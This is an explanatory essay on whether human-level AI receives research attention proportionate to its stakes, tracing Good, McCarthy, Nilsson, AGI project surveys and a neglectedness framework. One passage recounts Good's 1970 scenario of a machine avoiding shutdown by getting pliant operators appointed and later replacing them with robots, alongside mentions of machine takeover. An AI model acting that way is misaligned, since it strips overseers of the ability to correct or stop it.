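# How much research attention human-level AI receives relative to its potential stakes

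## What does the complaint say?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most paid work about as well as people can. If anyone builds it, the effects could range from ending much poverty and disease to human extinction. Since the 1960s, some researchers have complained that the subject gets too little study given these stakes.

The complaint has two versions. The capabilities complaint is that too few researchers try to build human-level AI. It is named after capabilities research, the usual term for work meant to make AI systems able to do more. The safety complaint is that too few researchers study what human-level AI would do to the world and how to prevent serious harm from it. In *AI Needs More Emphasis on Basic Research*, John McCarthy (1983) came close to the capabilities complaint when he wrote that too few people did basic research in AI compared with the number who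 worked on applications. Nils Nilsson, another of the field's founders, later made a similar point. An older text contains early forms of both complaints.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War, made the capabilities complaint in an extreme form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

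Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage tend to omit both this condition and the paper's opening sentence. Together, the two show that Good wanted the machine built early and knew that it could go badly wrong.

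Right after the condition, Good remarked that it was "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", as transcribed in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. It isn't clear which point he meant. If he meant the need for control, the remark is an early safety complaint. He more probably meant the explosion itself, because elsewhere in the paper, in lines that Barrat quotes, he took a remark by the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden to show that highly intelligent people can overlook it. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent for about twice the cost.

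A few years earlier, Good (1962) had sketched a route to such a machine in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then moving to that of a baby at many times the expense, and then to that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could educate this last machine and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. His guess for the date was 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would rule out the explosion, but thought it "odds on" that there was none. He gave no evidence for those odds.

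By 1970 Good was making the safety complaint openly. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) suggested that someone start an association to deal with the dangers of the machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, reprints his argument that even if the chance of the machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped that people would have discussed the implications and safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his famous opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

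### The article of 2014

Almost half a century after Good's paper, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the safety complaint in The Independent. Their 2014 article ran under a headline that included the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" Prompted by *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman machine, they warned readers against dismissing the idea as science fiction. They argued that no physical law stops anyone from arranging particles to compute better than a human brain does. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

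The four compared AI to a superior alien civilisation that sends word it will arrive in a few decades. Nobody would simply tell the aliens to call when they got here, they wrote, but that is more or less how the world treats AI. They wrote that "little serious research is devoted to these issues" outside non-profit institutes, and named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted a version on its site that has "small non-profit institutes", which makes the claim a little stronger.

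The article contains no count of researchers, papers or money, so the claim rests on what its authors knew of the field. Russell, who co-wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, was better placed to judge this than the physicists were. According to a notice from the University of Cambridge (2014), Hawking, Tegmark and Russell also sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, so they had some interest in the view that more such bodies were needed. These are reasons to want figures, though they don't show that the claim is wrong.

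The article describes an arms race in information technology backed by "unprecedented investments." It expresses alarm at how little thought went into the consequences compared with the money spent on the machines, rather than at the machines' capabilities.

### Where the two complaints conflict

Unlike the aliens in the comparison, who come whatever people on Earth do, human-level AI arrives only if people build it. The two complaints start to conflict here, because more builders, if their work succeeds, bring the arrival closer and leave safety researchers less time. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, warned of this in a post that Fortune (2025) reported. He wrote that no laboratory has a solution to alignment, the problem of keeping AI working toward human goals and values, and that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time".

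A person can still consistently hold both complaints. Someone who thinks human-level AI is very distant may want more of every kind of research, since a few extra builders would not use up the time that safety work needs. Others have argued that building AI would itself make us safer. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in a 1988 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, granted that intelligent machines threaten our existence but held that we have very little choice about building them. He argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster will come sooner or later, and that a fast-growing culture is better able to deal with it. The strength of this argument depends on how soon the other disasters are likely. Delaying AI by a few decades would add almost nothing to the danger from asteroids or the expansion of the sun, both on Moravec's list, though it might matter for viruses.

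In 1982, also according to Muehlhauser's timeline, Good suggested producing an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems that stand in the way of an ethical machine. That would make capabilities research a shortcut for safety research, but it means taking advice from a machine whose trustworthiness is in doubt. The condition in the 1965 paper has the same weakness, because the machine must already be docile before it will tell anyone how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician whose 1993 essay appears in The Decoder, thought that Good had avoided the most disturbing consequences of his idea. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

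A surge of money into capabilities research weakens the complaint that such research is neglected, but it strengthens the complaint that safety research is neglected, unless safety research grows along with it.

### What counts as human-level AI

Most people now call the goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they mean only roughly the same thing by it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares three companies' definitions. OpenAI's is "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft acknowledges a common view of AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks. A system that only matched people at most cognitive tasks would meet Google's definition, but not OpenAI's or the one Microsoft describes. None of the three definitions specifies whether the human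 in the comparison is the best at each task, an average person or someone picked at random.

Expert surveys also use inconsistent definitions. They often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines as systems that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites surveys that use the same phrase for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An expert could reasonably expect one long before the other. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out employment and requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, tested in ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception.

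A definition based on paid work is close to what Nilsson called the employment test, which MIRI lists among several practical tests for AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ too much in upbringing, schooling and tools for "the level of a human" to mean anything exact, and that humans are not general problem-solvers, only well adapted to the tasks they face. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants a mathematical theory of general intelligence, but it matters much less for a question about research attention. A funder needs to know what would change in the world, and machines that could take over most jobs would change a great deal even if nobody could say exactly which worker they had matched.

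The definition also doesn't specify a method. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which matches our performance by any means. Research on machines that imitate human thought is therefore not the same as research toward human-level AI.

### Kinds of research

In 1957, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt created the Perceptron, an early piece of capabilities research. It was an artificial neural network, a set of simulated neurons with adjustable connections, that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. Barrat writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate it in 1960 and that work on such networks prompted him to write his paper.

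AI safety research is work meant to prevent serious harm from capable AI systems. In an example from 1970, which Muehlhauser reprints, Good asked whether people could stop an ultraintelligent machine by switching off its power. He doubted it, because the machine could recommend that its own operators be appointed and well paid, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

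AI ethics research deals with harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. For example, *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines whether research on racial harm, including harm to Black communities, has grown as fast as safety research.

The borders between these kinds of research are partly historical. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety and ethics became separate fields from the mid-2010s, and ethics gathered around principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability, with its own conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) treats both as branches of work on harmless, "aligned" systems. It describes safety research as centred on deceptive or scheming behaviour and existential risk, and ethics research as centred on present harms and social bias. Some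 papers fall between the two. The border with capabilities research is no clearer, since a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

Much safety research concerns long-term risk, meaning the risk of catastrophe, up to human extinction, from AI more capable than today's. "Long-term" here refers to the kind of AI, so the term still applies if someone expects such AI within a few years. The stakes can mean either the size of the catastrophe or its size weighted by its probability. Good treated probability and size separately in 1970, when he described a small chance and enormous repercussions. A separate argument is needed to show how much research that combination would justify.

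### Measuring attention

Research attention has no single unit. People who try to measure it use papers, people, money or expressed concern, and each can mislead:

- Papers: a count misses work that companies keep to themselves and work that appears outside the chosen venues, which for Roytburg and Miller were twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences.
- People: a headcount treats someone who gives the subject an afternoon a week like someone who does nothing else, unless the counter converts both into full-time equivalents, the amount of work that one full-time person does.
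- Money: a total for one kind of funder misses the rest, so when GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* reports an impression that the topic got little attention from philanthropists, that leaves out what companies and governments spent.
- Expressed concern: a signature is not work, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recounts, while their companies built more capable systems.

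Even a perfect count wouldn't settle whether to compare a field with its own past (absolute growth) or with the rest of AI research (share), and the two comparisons can give different results. In the conference papers that *Whose Safety?* covers, the number of safety papers rose by a much larger factor than their share did, because the total number of papers was growing too. Ethics papers multiplied over the same years while their share hardly changed.

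Research is adequate if there is as much of it as the problem needs. If someone had founded Good's association in 1970, the number of such bodies would have gone from none to one, a faster relative increase than any later year could match. Yet one association might still have been far too little for a machine that Good thought could decide the survival of the species. A small share of research can also be enough if the problem is easy or if a few people can solve it for everyone. Hawking and his co-authors were judging adequacy when they wrote of "little serious research". Neither growth figures nor a low share can settle whether they were right without some estimate of how much work the problem needs.

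## Did AI researchers give up on human-level AI as a goal?

Most AI researchers stopped working directly toward human-level AI within a few decades of the field's founding. Historians often treat the Dartmouth Summer Research Project of 1956 as the start of the field. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester based their proposal for the project on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

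In a 1971 lecture draft, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy granted that programs for playing chess or proving theorems had been worthwhile. But he reminded researchers that they also had to pay attention to general AI, which could tackle any problem a human can.

### McCarthy's case for basic research

McCarthy argued that AI had too little basic research in a message he wrote as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society in the United States. It appeared in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 4, No. 4) on 15 December 1983. He judged that the ratio of basic to applied work was lower in AI than in the older sciences or the rest of computer science, though he gave no numbers. He thought this mattered because human-level AI would require fundamental conceptual advances. Even the ten-year plans of groups in America, Europe and Japan,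 he wrote, called for more basic research than anyone was doing.

McCarthy blamed government agencies first. The Mansfield amendment of 1970 required the Defense Department to show a military use for the research it paid for, and the department's research agency, DARPA, was the largest supporter of AI. At about the same time, the National Science Foundation moved much of its money to a programme called Research Applied to National Needs. McCarthy also suspected that some people had left research for commercial money, but admitted that he didn't know how many. He dismissed much of the theoretical work as irrelevant, because making one more algorithm run faster wouldn't lead to human-level intelligence. He also complained that large numbers of researchers made the same mistakes together. For example, he thought the study of natural language paid too much attention to syntax and too little to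 meaning.

McCarthy's working file for the message, *First AAAI presidential message* (1983), also contains an earlier draft in which he put most of the blame on AI itself. He wrote that basic research was very difficult, and that one reason so few people worked on the fundamental problems was that no one could say precisely what they were. In notes from that August, *To do as president* (1983), he wrote that sponsors were distorting the field but that "it's really more our fault than theirs". This weakens the complaint as a demand for more people, because a funder who agreed with him would still have struggled to know what to fund. McCarthy did offer a partial agenda, in which researchers would formalise common-sense knowledge, design experiments that teach something when they fail, and find problems that could do for AI what the fruit fly had done for genetics.

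In a September draft, *Basic research in AI committee* (1984), McCarthy reported that Congress had cut $21 million for basic AI research from DARPA's budget. The reasoning, as he understood it, was that AI had become a usable technology, so NSF could look after the science. He thought it entirely unlikely that NSF would replace the money, and he saw few if any companies doing basic research to support the technology they were trying to use. He also claimed that the same thing had happened in the early 1970s, when researchers with money for short-term practical projects quietly did some basic research on the side. By 1984, he said, the results of this "bootlegging" were much better known than those of the official projects. McCarthy named no examples, and he was defending his own kind of work, so the claim is hard to weigh.

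In all this, he called for basic research as a way to reach human-level AI. He tied the two more closely in a 2005 manifesto, where he asked basic researchers to measure their work by how far it advanced the field toward human-level AI.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson (1995) described the same retreat in *Eye on the Prize*. He wrote that AI began with the goal of programs that could solve problems as generally as people do, then shifted to "performance programs", which are competent only in one specialised area. He predicted that the field was about to turn back toward general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools.

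Ten years later Nilsson was still arguing for the turn, in an article called *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reprints, his examples included roofer's helper, paralegal, home health aide, computer programmer, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those, and answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

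An engineer could in principle pass the test with thousands of separate programs, one for each job. Nilsson argued against this and called for general-purpose, "educable" systems that start with a limited set of built-in abilities and can be taught any of the thousands of jobs (quoted in Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*). His preference is a judgement about engineering. It doesn't follow from the test, which only measures how many jobs can be done, so someone could accept the test and still favour specialised programs.

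The test lets people measure intelligence without first defining it. Its weakness is that it counts whole jobs rather than the tasks that make them up. Machines that did nine-tenths of every job on Nilsson's list might score zero while transforming the economy.

### The founders at Dartmouth in 2006

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a three-day conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 summer project. Five of the original participants came: McCarthy, Minsky, Trenchard More, Oliver Selfridge and Ray Solomonoff. McCarthy acknowledged that the project had disappointed him as a collaboration, because people came at different times and mostly kept to their own research.

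Minsky complained that too many people in AI tried to do what was popular and published only their successes. He said that AI could never be a science until it published its failures too. He thought progress depended on a few bright researchers who pursued their own good ideas instead of repeating what their advisers had done, and he regretted that students were going into business or law. Doubling the size of the field would not address his complaint if the newcomers all worked on the same popular topics.

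The five disagreed about what AI would be like in 2056. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by then but not assured. Selfridge expected computers to plan more and incorporate feelings, but to fall short of human level. More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination. Solomonoff believed really smart machines were not far off and worried about the power such technology gives to individuals and governments. Minsky talked about what progress would require and gave no date. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster, was confident that a machine could pass the Turing test within 25 years, but many people at the conference disagreed.

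Even the field's founders disagreed about whether human-level AI was within reach, so a young researcher choosing a topic in 2006 had good reason to hesitate before pursuing it.

### Why researchers chose narrow problems

Funders wanted results within a few years. In addition to the cuts McCarthy described, the American and British governments stopped funding undirected AI research in 1974, after criticism from the mathematician James Lighthill and pressure from Congress.

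Narrow problems also make success easy to recognise. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, nobody could dispute the result, although Adams and colleagues point out that the system would have needed substantial reprogramming to do anything else. General intelligence has no comparably clear test. When Adams and colleagues began work on a roadmap to AGI at a 2009 workshop, they found at first that they had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed destination. They considered a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of general intelligence practically impossible and adopted Nilsson's goal of automating most paid tasks as the best available substitute.

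Broken promises had also made human-level AI an embarrassing goal. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, had forecast a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. A report on the future of AI research by AAAI (2025), now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, describes several "winters" that followed such over-promising. Before the rise of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), even many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed the statistical rigour of their work. Nilsson thought this concern for respectability had a "stultifying effect" on some of his colleagues, who had retreated from "strong AI", which tries to mechanise human-level intelligence, to "weak AI", which provides aids to human thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the remark in *Superintelligence* (2014),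 in a passage that Santilli reproduces, and adds that Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston had expressed similar views.

The same caution held back the argument that machines more capable than humans might escape human control, since academics generally disliked futuristic talk. According to AAAI, the AI community learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom took over that role. Researchers who would not say they were trying to build human-level AI were unlikely to study what it would do.

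Narrow work may nevertheless have been the sounder science, because its results are easier to test than claims about general intelligence. At the 2006 conference, Eugene Charniak said that statistics had taken over natural language processing "because it works". Peter Norvig of Google cited a research team that had produced reasonably accurate translation between Arabic and English without an Arabic speaker. Pat Langley countered that AI would have to return to its roots in psychology to reach human level. Some people expected narrow work to produce general AI not much later than a direct attempt would. Others doubted this because specialised programs yield few ideas that apply to other problems, as had happened with chess.

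McCarthy was less opposed to narrow work than he sounds, since he had no objection to a small problem if someone chose it for what it would teach. He admired the Soviet computer scientist A. S. Kronrod's description of chess as the fruit fly of AI, but complained that chess programming had become a sport in which faster hardware often won.

Later events partly support each side. Large language models, the systems behind most of the current hope for AGI, owe far more to the statistical study of language than to the formal logic that McCarthy favoured. But Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) recall in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field neglected deep learning for decades, for reasons that turned out to be misguided, while industry concentrated on expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. The serious mistake was that so many people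 followed the same fashion, which Minsky complained about in 2006 and McCarthy in 1983.

### How many projects still aimed at AGI?

Some researchers never gave up the goal, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to count their projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72. Nearly all of the increase came from better searching.

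Both surveys relied on published information, such as the proceedings of the AGI conferences, the field's journal, company websites and web searches. For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first. They used what they learned to revise the number of projects active in 2017 from 45 to 70. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020, along with 15 new ones, so the increase they could detect was two projects, from 70 to 72.

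Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted most of the projects into three clusters:

- Companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity and did some work on safety.
- University projects that aimed to advance knowledge and did no visible work on safety. Many of them had money from military research agencies such as DARPA.
- Small private companies with various goals and no visible work on safety.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute found no large government project, and the nine projects with military connections mostly did basic research. Between 2017 and 2020, the number of academic projects fell a little and the number of corporate ones rose. The institute considers its count of projects a minimum, because it searched mainly in English and could see only what projects chose to publish.

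The number of projects is a poor measure of effort, because the largest had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two Swiss brain-simulation projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Fitzgerald and colleagues also defined AGI loosely, as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. They noted that such a system need not be very advanced, so some of the 72 projects may not have been aiming at human level. They did exclude a large group of would-be projects that announced a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it. Despite these limitations, the surveys show that dedicated AGI research was still a minority pursuit in 2020, with a few big organisations and many small ones.

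### Companies adopt the goal

Within three years the goal had become central to the industry. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a 2023 survey of experts, notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have the stated goal of building AGI. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his essay *Reflections* that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. OpenAI's definition, which requires machines to outperform people, is a stricter version of Nilsson's employment test, and Nilsson's colleagues might have thought it far too difficult.

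Companies can also declare a goal to advertise themselves. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* accuses companies that build very large models of constantly asserting that AGI is months or weeks away, and of making this central to their pitch to investors. Its evidence for this is weak. It cites Altman's essay, which expresses confidence about a method, and a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4, but neither forecasts AGI within weeks. The institute is right, though, that the companies gain from sounding close to AGI, so their statements alone can't show how much of their research is aimed at it. Their spending on ever larger models is better evidence, but still ambiguous, because the same models earn money as products.

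The ambiguity matters less than it would have in 1984, when McCarthy could separate the companies, which applied existing technology, from the basic researchers who might reach human-level AI. If a company now trains a model to do more kinds of work than the last one did, the company makes progress by Nilsson's measure, whatever its motive.

### What other researchers think of the goal

For its 2025 report, AAAI surveyed 475 people, of whom 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students. When asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Scaling up here mainly means adding computing power and data. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is narrower than the survey question, which covered current AI approaches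 in general.

The 76 per cent figure comes from a self-selected group, because respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the share who chose AGI was somewhere in that range, the 76 per cent represents between about 150 and 260 people. AAAI published the report in March 2025, so respondents were judging the systems of that time or earlier, and stronger systems may since have changed some minds.

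van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, draws attention to another result. Given a choice of priorities, 77 per cent preferred to design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 per cent preferred to pursue AGI directly. The two options don't exclude each other, because someone could want AGI and want its risks to be acceptable. The result shows that most respondents would not put AGI first. It doesn't show that they reject it, and other answers suggest that they don't. According to The Decoder, 70 per cent opposed a halt to research until safety mechanisms are in place, while 82 per cent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop.

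More direct evidence on whether academics gave up comes from the chapter on reasoning, where 47 per cent of respondents called a focus on human-level reasoning essential and another 41.6 per cent called it valuable. Support for research on reasoning in specific domains was about as high. Most of these researchers apparently want both kinds of work and doubt that the companies' present method will be enough for AGI. Over 60 per cent thought that a system with human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, working with explicit rules and logic as McCarthy's programs did.

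Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, criticised the companies for investing vast sums in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what was going on. He made the remarks to New Scientist, and TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* repeated them. McCarthy similarly thought in 1983 that nobody would reach human-level intelligence by building ever larger systems of the kind then in fashion. Those systems were collections of rules and facts, very different from neural networks that learn from data, so even if McCarthy was right about them, that is only weak evidence that Russell is right now.

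### The case against AGI as a guiding goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further than the doubters in the AAAI survey. They argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal at all, whether or not anyone can reach it. They describe six "traps" that make it hard to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people share a word and assume that they share a goal, although their definitions conflict.
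- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts permit inflated claims, as when researchers call a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual context "imagination".
- Presuming value-neutrality: a definition of intelligence looks purely technical but contains judgements about which abilities are worth having.
- Goal lottery: luck or incentives decide which goals people adopt. OpenAI's emphasis on economic value is one of their examples.
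- Generality debt: researchers rely on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for. The authors list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning and note that most papers define none.
- Normalised exclusion: the field sets its goals without many of the disciplines and communities that have a stake in them.

They recommend setting more specific goals, pursuing several goals and approaches at once, and involving a wider range of people in choosing them. If the field needs one unifying goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings".

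Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a strong point about consensus, since even the companies' definitions of AGI conflict. But the trap of assuming agreement is avoidable, and they concede that some advocates of AGI avoid it by examining the disagreements openly. Nilsson avoided it by listing the jobs a machine would have to do. They would probably answer that his test makes economic value the measure of AI, which they consider contentious on engineering and social grounds. That is a fair objection to using the test to say what AI research should be for, but it has less force when the test is used only to describe a machine that would change the world. Their own fallback goal is also vaguer than any definition of AGI they criticise.

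Adams and colleagues held almost the opposite view in 2012, at least about their own part of the field. They thought the greatest non-technical obstacle to AGI was the lack of a common framework in which researchers could collaborate and compare results. A shared goal speeds up work when the route is fairly clear, but it does damage when everyone takes the same wrong route, as with expert systems. Researchers can accept the call for several approaches and still want to reach human-level AI. Nilsson, who certainly wanted to, said at the 2006 conference that there were many routes to the summit.

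Even if Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that AGI is a bad goal for science, the stakes are no lower, because companies are pursuing it anyway and could succeed.

### Does the complaint still hold?

The complaint that too few people try to build human-level AI no longer applies to the largest companies. They have said they aim to build it, employ a growing number of AI researchers, and have the computing power the work seems to need.

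The complaint still holds in universities, but the cause has changed. In 1984, a professor might have avoided human-level AI for fear of looking foolish or losing a grant. Academics can now name the goal without embarrassment, but AAAI notes that the scale and cost of the leading models keep them from developing such models. They also may not think that larger systems are the way to reach human-level AI.

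Universities could still do the research that McCarthy, Minsky and Russell have asked for, by studying how these systems work and trying ideas that the companies neglect. How much the shortage of basic research matters depends on whether scaling up current methods is enough to reach human-level AI. If it isn't, as most of the AAAI respondents expected, human-level AI requires new ideas that too few people are looking for, and McCarthy's 1983 message still applies. If it is, the companies can build human-level AI without that research, but they will understand less about how it works.

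## How much research would the stakes justify?

The complaint that human-level AI gets too little research rests on an argument from its stakes, which has four premises:

1. Human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous harm.
2. The chance that it will do so is not negligible.
3. Research can change the outcome.
4. More research would still add something to what people already do.

The argument for more research supports both complaints, because capabilities research affects how soon people get the benefits of human-level AI, and safety research affects whether they avoid a catastrophe.

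The four premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because people who move into AI research leave other work undone. The argument also needs the premise that the extra research is worth more than what the same people and money would otherwise achieve. Someone who doubts this premise can accept that the stakes are vast and still reject the conclusion.

### Testing the premises

People who agree that the stakes of building machines that could do most paid work are enormous can still disagree about whether to hurry, because they may weigh the benefits and dangers differently. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, recalls a thought experiment from his earlier work. Suppose AGI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carried a one-time chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to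 well-being, people should accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the acceptable chance falls to 2 per cent or less. It rises again to about 25 per cent if AI would also halve death rates, because a lower risk of dying from other causes, such as cancer, would offset some of the risk from AI.

The probability is harder to establish, because there are no past cases to count. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Such answers are weak evidence about the true risk, but the premise only requires that the risk not be negligible. If the researchers' estimates were five times too high, there would still be a risk of 1 or 2 per cent to plan for.

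The premise that research can change the outcome is more doubtful. If control of advanced AI turns out to be easy, companies will manage it without extra research. If it turns out to be impossible, technical research can't provide it, although a proof of impossibility would be a strong reason not to build the machines. Research matters most between these extremes, where the problem can be solved, but not in time without more work. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) admit that they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. They argue that people have done comparatively little work on many of them, so more may well bring progress. That inference is reasonable, but it would fail if the problems were neglected because nobody knew how to begin.

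Even useful research may add little if others would soon have done it anyway. Owen Cotton-Barratt points out in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute that this makes the average value of research in a field the wrong guide. A funder should ask how much further along the field will be at each later date because of the extra work. Companies expect to profit from capabilities research, so if one group misses a result, another will probably find it. This is less certain in safety research, because the companies bear only part of the harm if something goes wrong.

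### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A framework that is popular among people who compare global problems separates the questions that the argument from stakes runs together. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets it out. 80,000 Hours is an organisation that advises people on careers, and it credits the framework to the funder Coefficient Giving. The framework has three factors:

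- Importance, or scale: how much better the world would be if people solved the problem.
- Tractability, or solvability: what fraction of the problem people would solve if they doubled the work on it.
- Neglectedness: how little work people already do on it.

Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved, tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources from one extra dollar or researcher. The factors are defined this way because multiplying them cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar or researcher, which is what a funder cares about.

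Ageing shows why a low ratio of attention to stakes isn't enough to establish that a problem deserves more research. According to 80,000 Hours, almost two-thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, yet only a tiny number of research institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing. One reason scientists neglect the problem is that many of them believe it is very hard to solve, so their neglect may be sensible.

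80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. AI safety may be neglected for bad reasons, such as competition. Jones, in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company is better off racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives Boeing's 737 MAX as an example of the harm competition can do. Boeing took shortcuts to keep pace with a rival, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. But researchers may also neglect AI safety for a respectable reason, if they can't find a promising place to start. McCarthy made a similar point about basic research in 1983.

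The framework's results also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. A narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to look better than a broad one, such as global health. Indirect work is similarly hard to account for. Much of the progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims, and much progress on AI safety could come from engineers who only want a product to be reliable. 80,000 Hours excludes such work from its measure of neglectedness and instead lowers the problem's tractability score, because doubling the direct work achieves less if people doing indirect work have already tried the promising approaches.

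### What is one more researcher worth?

The framework becomes more precise with an assumption about how quickly returns diminish. Let V be the stakes, R the amount of work people already do, and k the tractability of the problem. If returns are logarithmic, the total benefit of the work is

B = kV ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of R then adds the same amount, kV ln(2), or about 0.69kV, whether it takes the field from 10 researchers to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. If a doubling would solve 10 per cent of the problem, k is about 0.14. The value of one more unit of work is the derivative of B with respect to R:

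dB/dR = kV/R

The three parts of this expression match the three factors: V is importance, k is tractability and 1/R is neglectedness.

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on a problem with stakes of 100, and 10 work on a problem with stakes of 10. If k is the same for both, one more researcher is worth 100k/1000 = 0.1k on the larger problem and 10k/10 = 1k on the smaller. The next researcher should work on the smaller problem, where they would do ten times as much good. So large stakes alone don't justify adding people to a field.

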